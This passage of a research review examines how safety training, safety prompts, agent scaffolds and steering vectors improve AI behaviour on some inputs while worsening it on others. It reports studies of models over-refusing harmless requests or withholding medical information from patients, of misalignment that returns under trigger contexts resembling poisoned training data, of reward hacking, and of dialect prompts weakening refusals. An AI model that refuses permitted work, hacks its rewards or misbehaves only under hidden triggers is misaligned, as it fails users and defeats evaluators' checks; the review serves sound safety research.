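*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models, which score text during RLHF, matched human preferences less accurately on African-American English, by 4% on average. They often scored it below equivalent text in White Mainstream English, and they scored replies in White Mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in African-American English. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn the same bias, just as detoxified models learned it from toxicity labels. The study's findings are about reward models, though, and don't establish how much of the bias reaches the finished language model.

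*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that writing in a dialect can reduce refusals. Models refused more often when users said they were Black, but only 0.6 percentage points more often when the prompt was written in African-American English instead. Prompts in Singlish, an English dialect of Singapore, reduced refusals by 3.5 points. On political prompts, dialect cut the refusal rate from 8.2% to nearly zero. Fewer refusals help users with harmless questions, but they also make harmful requests in dialect more likely to succeed.

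Some evidence also suggests that safety training reduces differences between dialects. Models tend to write simpler explanations for prompts in African-American English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version whose safeguards had been removed. On prompts in the dialect, the uncensored version's answers scored 11% higher on a measure of reading ease, while accuracy dropped by only 1%. The paper suggests that the safeguards had limited this tendency. But the comparison covers only prompts in the dialect, so the uncensored version may write more simply for everyone.

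### Who gets refused

Several studies have found that finished models treat groups of people differently, but they did not test whether safety training caused the difference. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models were often more willing to attack disabled people than prominent racial and religious groups. The models also refused some harmless prompts about the prominent groups. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused 2.8% of the prompts in BOLD, a dataset whose prompts are all harmless. Raw refusal rates can exaggerate gaps between groups, because some groups appear more often in the toxic parts of a test set. After adjusting for this, the paper still found gaps of up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken.

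Whether a model refuses a question can depend on the user's background as well as the subject. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. The 2024 version of Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to answer some of these users' questions on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy but answered the same questions for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse these users more often than they did when there was no biography. The researchers suggest that RLHF may discourage models from answering people they might mislead, but they did not test a model without RLHF for comparison.

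A model that responds can also fail the user by ignoring a real difference between groups, such as the higher rate of some diseases among people of particular ancestry. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DART* that safety-tuned models often avoid acknowledging such differences. On 280 realistic questions about medicine, law, policy and education, their starting model refused 34.3% and appropriately acknowledged or ignored group differences in 39.8%. After they retrained it to correct the problem, it refused 3.0% and responded appropriately in 77.5%.

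Excessive caution can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test, the model had to say whether a question called for treating groups differently. A habit of ignoring differences would have helped it on the questions where groups should be treated alike, but it got only 11.3% of those right. Pan and colleagues also found that training the model only for accuracy made its explanations more harmful, so a fix for over-caution may also need checking for subgroup harm.

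Some of the evidence that more safety training causes more over-refusal is correlational. *DART* cites results from OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, on which models with more aggressive safety training refused more often.

### Patients and doctors asking about the same case

*IatroBench*, the medical benchmark described earlier, includes 22 pairs of prompts in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same case. Gringras scored what each response left out, using the benchmark's scale from 0 to 4. The five models other than GPT-5.2 scored an average of 0.38 points worse when the patient asked. All five scored worse with the patient, though Mistral Large's gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

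To find out what the models withheld, Gringras used a checklist of six to eight actions that a good response should include. Some, such as giving a schedule for reducing a sedative, conflict with the caution that safety training is meant to instil, while others, such as warning that stopping the drug suddenly is dangerous, don't. If models simply wrote better answers for doctors, those answers should include both kinds of action more often.

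Instead, the gap was almost entirely in the actions that conflict with caution. Models included 82.0% of these for doctors and 68.9% for patients, a difference of 13.1 percentage points. For the other actions, the difference was only 1.7 points. The individual models varied widely, as the doctor's rate minus the patient's shows:

| Model | Actions that conflict with caution | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
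| Llama 4 Maverick | +19.4 points | +2.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +18.1 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +16.2 | +12.1 |
| Mistral Large | +8.6 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +3.8 | −0.7 |
| All five | +13.1 | +1.7 |

In the sedative example, Claude Opus 4.6 withheld information it had, and Gringras treats the model as a clear case of this behavior. But across the checklist, Claude also gave doctors much more of the information that doesn't conflict with caution, so most of its gap could reflect a general tendency to write fuller answers for doctors.

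The checklist results come from only eight of the 22 pairs. When Gringras treated each pair as one observation, the evidence that the gap differed between the two kinds of action was weaker (p = 0.07). The scores also depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the responses, including its own, and its scores gave Claude a gap of 0.65. Gemini 3 Flash scored a different set of responses with a more lenient rule about referrals. Its scores gave Claude a gap of 0.06, and most of the overall gap came from Llama 4.

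Gringras tested no model both before and after safety training, so the gap, like the benchmark's other results, doesn't show an effect of that training. The two prompts in each pair also differ in more than who is asking. The doctors' questions use more technical language, imply that a clinician will supervise the patient, and contain at least one different clinical detail. In 14 of the pairs, the judge compared the two responses with different model answers.

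Before testing, Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training they appeared to have had and predicted that those with more would show larger gaps. The results didn't support this. The rank correlation was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only five models, it had to exceed 0.90 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Llama 4, ranked as having the least safety training, had the largest gap on the actions that conflict with caution.

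GPT-5.2 returned empty responses to 73 of 220 doctors' prompts but answered all 220 patients' prompts. Nearly all the empty responses had used up the maximum length, so the model may have run out of room before it wrote any visible text. Gringras couldn't determine whether a safety filter was involved and excluded these responses from the main comparison.

### Defences that worsen privacy or fairness

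A defence against harmful requests can also increase other risks. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) present CrossRiskEval in *From Defender to Devil?* as a method for checking how a defence against one risk affects others. They compared five safety-trained models with the versions they were made from. Two of the five had learned from human preferences about safe responses, and the other three had undergone "unlearning", further training intended to remove harmful knowledge or behaviour.

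The table shows three of the six privacy and fairness measures. All the figures are relative changes, so +50% could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 40% to 60%.

| Safety-trained model | Direct requests for private data answered | Email addresses leaked | Errors in recognising stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B (preferences) | −83% | +3% | −31% |
| Llama 2 (preferences) | +32%* | +2%* | −26% |
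| Vicuna (unlearning) | −7% | +10% | +57% |
| Mistral (unlearning) | +6% | +52% | +100% |
| Zephyr (unlearning) | −37% | +27% | +1% |

*Not statistically significant.

CrossRiskEval compares types of risk, but its privacy prompts can also be treated as two subgroups of inputs. Some were direct requests for private information. Others were unfinished sentences, such as one that gave a person's name and stopped just before their email address, to test whether the model would fill in a real address from its training data. After safety training, Zephyr answered 37% fewer of the direct requests but leaked 27% more addresses.

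The effects on fairness varied more. Both preference-trained models became better at recognising stereotypes, while all three unlearned models became worse, though Zephyr only slightly. A fairness defence that edited Llama 2 to reduce gender stereotypes also increased its compliance with harmful requests by 72% and its refusals of harmless ones by 20%.

Meng and colleagues attribute these side effects to neurons that affect two risks in opposite ways, so changing them to reduce one risk increases the other. They found that changes in these neurons usually matched the changes in behaviour.

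The significance tests deserve some scepticism. For multiple-choice and similar tasks, the researchers ran each model five times at temperature 0, where repeated runs barely differ. Even a trivial change can then look statistically significant, as Zephyr's 1% change in stereotype errors did. All the models are also small and several generations old. The results show that such trade-offs can happen, but are a poor guide to their size in current models.

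### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

The clearest examples of inputs that safety fine-tuning leaves unsafe, rather than makes worse, come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. For example, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice.

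Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies for bad training data: mixing it with good data, training the model on good data afterwards, and adding an instruction to the bad data that made the behaviour seem acceptable. All three gave clean or much better results on standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble the bad training data.

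In one experiment, the researchers wrote thousands of recipes and put a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

None of the models gave a misaligned answer to an ordinary question. But when a user told the GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes that they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that test didn't reveal the problem either.

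The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the same kind of open-ended questions. They also told it to format each answer as a piece of text in Python code, to imitate the training data. The table compares GPT-4o's rates of misaligned answers after this mixed training with its rates after training only on insecure code.

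| Training of GPT-4o | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling code |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good data | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The top row comes from earlier work and may use different coding cues, so the comparison with the other rows is approximate. Even so, the remedies appear to have reduced misalignment on both kinds of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues likewise note that the remedies may still be worth using because they also lower the rate of misalignment on prompts that trigger it. Users whose prompts resemble code got an incomplete benefit compared with no remedy, so this is not a subgroup harm.

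A developer could see a low average rate of misaligned answers and wrongly conclude that the problem is completely fixed. If 1% of test prompts resembled code, and the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of those and 0.4% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 0.6%. A developer who didn't know what was wrong with the training data would have little reason to test code-like prompts separately.

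Averaged across questions, the rate on code-like prompts rose with the share of insecure code in the mixture, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. On those questions, replacing some of the insecure code with good data could make the model worse. The researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures and found that the differences were too large to be noise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a low overall rate can also hide a large change in one type of misbehaviour.

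Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the bad training data, is the remedy that comes closest to harming a subgroup of inputs. The instruction requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so that training is less likely to produce that behaviour when the instruction is absent. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. Ten models were then trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." In seven of them, the rate fell to 1% or less when the instruction was absent. When it was present, the rate was close to 100%.

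That is far above the original 31%, so inoculation seems to have made the model worse on prompts containing the instruction. The fairest comparison would be with an uninoculated model given the same instruction. The researchers tested uninoculated models with the same set of instructions and found no consistent pattern, as some instructions raised the rate and others lowered it. Different wording could also trigger the Hitler persona in the inoculated model, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The harm was much smaller for misaligned answers in general. Inoculation lowered their rate from 11% to 6% without the instruction, but the rate was 13% with it.

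These experiments used small amounts of supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues approximated one feature of reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers. With the inoculation instruction present, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change removed the problem completely.

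According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting. Their models had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and had become broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks using tools. The safety training had still helped on those tests, so this too is residual failure. A developer who relied on the chat results would have deployed a model that was still misaligned on some agentic tasks.

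Fine-tuning can make a model less safe on some topics even if the training data contains nothing bad. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained small models on sound advice, such as encouraging scientists to keep and share research data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' personal data, where it was inappropriate. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model, while scores on three general alignment tests hardly changed. In Llama-3-8B, the same training halved the rate on physical safety questions, from 20.9% to 10.4%. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not safety fine-tuning, but its opposite effects on the two topics are a qualitative interaction, which an average over topics would hide.

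Adding general safety examples to the training data didn't reliably prevent the problem, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. Examples from the affected subject reduced it substantially. *ContextLift* (2026), which reproduced the findings on emergent misalignment, also found that the context of the safety examples matters. General safety data left the model misaligned when a prompt resembled the bad training data. When the researchers instead put context sentences from the harmless training data before the safety examples, misalignment on prompts without a trigger fell to 1–6%, from 34–38% with no remedy. The model still gave the kind of bad advice found in its training data when users asked for it directly, and some misalignment remained on prompts whose context implied such a request.

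## When do safety prompts and agent scaffolds backfire?

Safety prompts and agent scaffolds can both improve a model's behaviour on some inputs and worsen it on others. Developers usually send a safety prompt with every request, so instructions written for harmful requests also accompany harmless ones. An agent scaffold is software that splits a task into several model calls. It can alter the input more than a safety prompt does, because each call may contain its own instructions and only part of the user's message.

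### Instructions that increase every kind of refusal

A safety instruction might reduce harmful answers by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it quicker to refuse both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured these effects separately with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The method converts each share to a z-score, its position on a normal curve (50% has a z-score of 0), and combines the two scores:

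d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave each of 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). After allowing for other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c, a model's leaning toward answering or refusing, but only 8% of the variation in d′, its ability to tell the requests apart. c averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving d′.

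If a model's d′ stays at 2.4, a typical value in the study, that change in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The evidence is thinnest for the three most advanced models, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on XSTest for a safety prompt added to Qwen3.5-27B. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 200 similarly worded harmful ones. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

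| XSTest prompts | Acceptable without the instruction | Acceptable with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (refusal is acceptable) | 118 of 200 (59.0%) | 157 of 200 (78.5%) | +19.5 points |
| Harmless (an answer is acceptable) | 217 of 250 (86.8%) | 190 of 250 (76.0%) | −10.8 points |
| All | 335 of 450 (74.4%) | 347 of 450 (77.1%) | +2.7 points |

The instruction improved the overall score but made the model worse on harmless prompts, so this is a qualitative interaction. Harmless prompts made up 56% of the test. By the formula b/(b + h) given earlier, the overall score would have fallen if they had made up more than 64%. That calculation treats refusing a harmless request as being as bad as answering a harmful one, and a developer may disagree. A fine-tuned version of the model refused only 3.6% to 9.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the system prompt.

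*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also found that prompts emphasising safety worsened over-refusal, and used this effect to reduce it. Its method finds which next tokens an extreme safety prompt makes more likely, then lowers their probability in the real response. Raising their probability instead makes the model refuse more.

Even a passing mention of safety may increase refusals. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small informal test in which two of four models refused a harmless paraphrasing task more often when the prompt included that phrase.

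### Wordings whose effects cancel out

Some prompt wordings improve answers to some questions and worsen answers to others for no visible reason. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 PhD-level science questions, each 100 times with an opening that began "Please" and 100 times with one that began "I order you".

The choice made little difference overall. The share of questions that the model answered correctly all 100 times was the same under both openings, and the share it answered correctly at least 51 times differed by 4 percentage points, which could be chance. But on individual questions, accuracy differed by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. Meincke and colleagues listed the ten largest differences in each direction without correcting for the number of questions tested, but 17 of these 20 would remain statistically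 significant under the strict Bonferroni correction.

These questions are not yet a subgroup in the sense used here, because nobody has found a feature that would identify them in advance. The experiment also can't show that politeness matters, because it tested only one polite wording and one commanding one, and any other change of wording might have shifted the results on individual questions just as much. Rewriting a safety prompt could cause similar shifts, even if the average stayed the same. But the science questions measure ability, so they don't show how large such shifts would be for safety.

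When an instruction about how to format the answer was removed, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly every time fell by 8.6 points, but the share it answered correctly at least 51 times hardly changed. An evaluator who checked only whether the model was usually right would have missed the loss of consistency.

### A safety instruction in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) claims that a safety instruction made groups of AI agents behave better in English and worse in Japanese. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment.) Each simulation placed ten agents in a closed residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, scripted events escalated from social friction to sexual coercion, punishment of those who resisted, and enforced silence. Fukui gave none, some or all of the agents a roughly 200-token instruction to refuse to take part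 in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure.

The main outcome was a "collective pathology index", calculated from how often the agents' utterances contained three kinds of text:

index = z(private monologue) + z(sexual content) − z(protective content)

Here z is a standardised score, so each part counts equally. Software identified monologue by brackets or asterisks, and the other two kinds of content by keyword lists.

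The table compares groups in which every agent had the instruction with groups in which none did. Hedges' g is the difference between their average scores, measured in standard deviations. A negative value means the index was lower with the instruction.

| Model | Runs per group | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | −1.844 (p < .001) | +0.771 (p = .038) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | −1.210 (p = .012) | −0.497 (p = .269) |
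| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 10 | −0.617 (p = .167) | −0.144 (p = .745) |

The Japanese reversal in the top row is based on 15 runs with the instruction and 15 without. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 1.92, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. In the abstract, Fukui describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered, but later says that this one was exploratory and that nobody had predicted the reversal.

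It is also unclear whether a higher index means worse behaviour. An agent that privately doubts what the group is doing raises the index, and an agent that objects to sexual coercion may use the same keywords as one that takes part. The agents' refusals suggest a different conclusion, because when the authority figure ordered silence, the instruction raised the refusal rate more in Japanese (from 52% to 74%) than in English (from 62% to 75%). At the point of forced intimacy, instructed agents refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English.

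Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals did less good because they appealed to group harmony instead of confronting anyone. About 89% of protective utterances in Japanese took this form, compared with 41% in English. But the Japanese share was almost identical with and without the instruction, so the instruction didn't cause it. Fukui wrote the instruction in English for every group, as many developers do. A Japanese translation might have produced a different result.

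A larger study with the same Llama model covered 16 languages and 1,174 runs. Fukui divided the languages into eight where the index rose in the first stage and eight where it fell, which guaranteed that the two groups' first-stage results wouldn't overlap. In the languages where the index had initially risen, its overall trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero (β = +0.20), while in the others it fell clearly (β = −0.49). The instruction therefore seems to help in some languages and do little in the rest, rather than harm them. Dutch, Italian and French had the largest initial increases, so the pattern isn't a simple divide between Western and Asian languages.

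The difference between the two groups also came entirely from private monologue. The instruction's effects on sexual and protective content did not differ significantly between the groups. A second index, which Fukui interprets as a gap between what agents say and what they do, rose in 15 of the 16 languages. But protective speech increases this index, so it can rise simply because agents follow the instruction to protect others.

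Fukui also tried to correct the problem by telling agents to address one another by name, but this did not reduce the pathology index. In Japanese simulations with the added instruction in English, the index was higher than with no safety instruction (g = +0.765, p = .040).

The other two models did not reproduce the Japanese reversal, but they are a weak test of it. Before the main runs, Fukui had required the instruction to increase protective words by at least 20%, to confirm that it was working as intended. Both models failed this check in both languages in the main runs, and GPT-4o-mini used 26% fewer protective words in Japanese with the instruction than without. With ten runs per group, a standard two-sided test would also have had less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as Llama's. Fukui concludes that the reversal is specific to Llama but acknowledges that the instruction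 may not have influenced the other models. At most, the four studies show that developers can't assume that a safety instruction tested in English will work equally well in other languages. They don't establish that it makes behaviour worse in any of them.

### A scaffold that moved models in opposite directions

The clearest evidence on scaffolds comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which reports 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds:

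- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model breaks the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, then combines the results.

Across all four benchmarks, models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct scaffolds, 75.0% with multi-agent scaffolds and 68.6% with map-reduce scaffolds. Map-reduce seemed to make almost no difference on the benchmark for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which has 500 opinion questions that make the user's views apparent. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that did not simply agree with the user.

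| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The table reports results by model, not by input. A developer who uses only Claude Opus 4.6 would find the 16.8-point loss by testing that model, without dividing the questions into groups. The table is a reason not to choose a scaffold for its average effect on other models, but it doesn't show that map-reduce harms any particular kind of question.

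An average over models also depends on which models it includes. In an earlier summary, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported that every scaffold reduced sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Gringras later removed Gemini's sycophancy results because they came from the wrong version of the model. The average change under map-reduce then shrank to 0.4 points, while the changes for Opus and Llama stayed the same.

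Gringras found that sycophancy rose by 6.2 points when the sub-questions a model wrote for itself mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and fell by 4.3 points when they didn't. This may help explain why the scaffold affected models differently, since Opus repeated such details about twice as often as Llama. But the model wrote these sub-questions after the scaffold had begun to affect it, so they can't be used to identify in advance which questions are at risk.

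Effects on individual questions can also cancel out within a benchmark. On a comparison set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed whether the answer was correct in 30.9% of cases, yet overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Some of those changes were probably run-to-run noise.

### Lost answer options and overcautious critics

Much of the harm from map-reduce seems to come from omitting the answer options in multiple-choice questions, which three of the four benchmarks use. When a model broke a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the options, so the intermediate calls, which handled most of the task, treated the question as open-ended. The options reappeared only in the final call. In a sample of 150 runs, half the original inputs contained answer options, but no more than 4% of the inputs to any of the intermediate calls did. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common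 misconceptions, fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

Gringras then added the answer options back to every intermediate call and retested five models on 200 questions each. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce, and 186 with the options restored. Restoring them recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. These questions came only from TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias. Ordinary users rarely send multiple-choice questions, so the measured loss may not carry over to real use. But a scaffold could do similar damage if it dropped some other essential part of a request, such as a patient's allergy.

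The multi-agent scaffold, which keeps the whole question, is a clearer case of harm to a subgroup of inputs. Each BBQ question asks which of two people did something. In ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say it can't tell. In the others, the passage identifies the person. The critic raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the others from 84.9% to 67.9%. A bias test with only ambiguous questions would have shown a small improvement. On BBQ, which has equal numbers of both types, average accuracy fell. It would have risen only if questions with a stated answer had made up less than about 10% of the test.

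Gringras tested whether the extra calls or their wording caused such losses by keeping the number of calls fixed and varying how insistently they told the model to check for bias. The mildest wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most insistent wording lowered it in all six, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). With that wording, models wrongly chose "unknown" on 31.6% of questions with a stated answer, up from 9.4% with no such check. But insistent prompts to check for misconceptions improved every model's score on TruthfulQA. Gringras did not apply the planned significance tests to these results, but the direction was the same in all six models.

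### Scoring that creates or reverses an effect

The fourth benchmark combines 375 harmless prompts that sound harmful with 125 harmful ones. Map-reduce raised its score by 8.4 points, mainly because refusals of harmless prompts fell by 13.7 points. If both figures cover the same responses, refusals of harmful prompts must have fallen by about 7 points. The scaffold therefore seems to have reduced refusals of both kinds of prompt, the opposite of a safety prompt's effect, and the score still rose because three quarters of the prompts are harmless.

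The results on this benchmark also depend on how the evaluator detects refusals. Gringras first used keyword matching, then switched to a language-model judge. The two methods agreed only modestly. The keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it showed DeepSeek's refusals of borderline requests weakening by 14.2 points under a scaffold, whereas the judge found a 3.6-point change in the other direction.

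Scaffolds tend to produce long passages of reasoning, which the keyword method could mistake for partial compliance. Direct answers contain less of this text, so the scoring errors occurred mostly in the scaffolded responses and looked like an effect of the scaffold. Similarly, if a judge were less accurate in one language than in another, its errors could make an intervention seem to affect the two groups of inputs differently.

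A simpler error increased the gap between two commercial scaffolds to 48 points on the factual questions about AI. The scoring software searched for a single capital letter, and in longer responses it took the word "I" as the answer. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw responses, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points.

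## Why does steering push some inputs the wrong way?

A steering vector adds the same numbers to a model's activations for every prompt. The effect depends on the prompt because the rest of the model combines those numbers with the activations the prompt produced. In tests on multiple-choice questions, vectors that worked on average moved about a third of inputs in the wrong direction.

### How a steering vector is built

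Most of the evidence concerns contrastive activation addition (CAA), a method that Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe the steps:

1. Collect questions with two answer options, only one of which shows the target behaviour. For example, a question might ask whether the model would say that it prefers to work unobserved, with the options "(A) No" and "(B) Yes".
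2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer appended, and record the activations at the answer token. The recording is made at one layer (a model processes text through a stack of layers).
3. Subtract the activations for the unwanted answer from those for the wanted one, and average the differences over all N questions.
4. When the model answers a new question, multiply the average by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at the same layer.

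In symbols, the steering vector is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where a is the activation, xᵢ is a question, and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its wanted and unwanted answers. The model then runs with λv added, where λ is the multiplier. Averaging should cancel whatever is peculiar to single questions and leave the behaviour they share.

To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The logit difference, m, is the wanted answer's logit minus the unwanted one's. They measure it at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero, the slope for a single input x simplifies to

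s(x) = Σ λ · m(x, λ) / Σ λ²

A slope of 1 means raising the multiplier by 1 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer over the unwanted one by about 2.7. If the slope is negative, the input is anti-steerable, meaning the vector moves behaviour the wrong way.

Computing the logits involves no random sampling, so a negative slope can't come from the run-to-run noise that produces false negative flips. But an anti-steerable input is not always a negative flip, because the model may still choose the wanted answer by a smaller margin.

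### How many inputs move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to examine steerability input by input. They used two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and 40 datasets, most of which test for a personality trait, an opinion or a risky tendency such as seeking power. Every behaviour had some anti-steerable inputs, meaning inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets these made up almost half of the inputs.

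Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 36 datasets with Llama 2. They compared the logit difference with and without steering at a multiplier of 1. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

Steering pushes some inputs the wrong way even on the datasets where it works best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports mean gains of 2.12 to 3.15 on the six most steerable datasets, depending on how the training prompts were written. Between 9.5% and 22.5% of the inputs in those datasets were anti-steerable. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the inputs were anti-steerable, and some vectors had a negative average effect.

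A developer would want to reduce many of the target behaviours. Subtracting a power-seeking vector should make a model less power-seeking, but on an anti-steerable input it would make the model more power-seeking.

### Which of these inputs can be identified in advance?

In Tan and colleagues' results, part of the variation between inputs was explained by whether the wanted answer was option A or B and, in datasets with yes-or-no answers, whether it was "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced both features in the training data, so the vectors shouldn't have favoured any of these answers, but models were still easier to steer toward some than others. Steering toward "Yes" generally worked better than steering toward "No", while the favoured letter varied between datasets. The two features accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

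An evaluator who knows the desired answer can see both features before the model responds, so these features define subgroups in the sense used here. Steering would harm such a subgroup only if the subgroup's average slope were negative, not just smaller than that of other inputs.

Answer letters are also of little use outside tests, because ordinary prompts don't have them. The yes-or-no feature might matter more, because a vector that works better when the right answer is "Yes" could help users less when the right answer is "No". The experiment doesn't test this in ordinary conversation.

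The surrounding instructions are a more practical feature because a developer can test them separately. Tan and colleagues built vectors with a neutral system prompt, then tested them when the system prompt or user encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering usually still worked, though less well on average. It tended to transfer worse when the new instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This pattern is awkward for safety work because developers often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

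How well steering works also depends on the behaviour being steered. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This can help a developer choose which behaviours to steer, but it doesn't identify the prompts that steering would push the wrong way.

Whether an input is anti-steerable can also depend on how the vector was made. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. The results were fairly consistent across the seven kinds for which datasets were easy to steer, but much less consistent for individual inputs. With one kind, the ranking of inputs even tended to be the reverse of the ranking with several other kinds. A list of anti-steerable inputs found with one vector may therefore be wrong for another vector for the same behaviour.

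### When a behaviour has no single direction

The steering vector is an average, so it represents the questions well only if their activation differences point in similar directions. Braun and colleagues measured this agreement by the cosine similarity between each question's difference and the vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Datasets with more agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

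The vector's length also reflects this agreement. If dᵢ is the activation difference for question i and θᵢ is its angle to the vector, the definition of v implies that

|v| = (1/N) Σ |dᵢ| cos θᵢ

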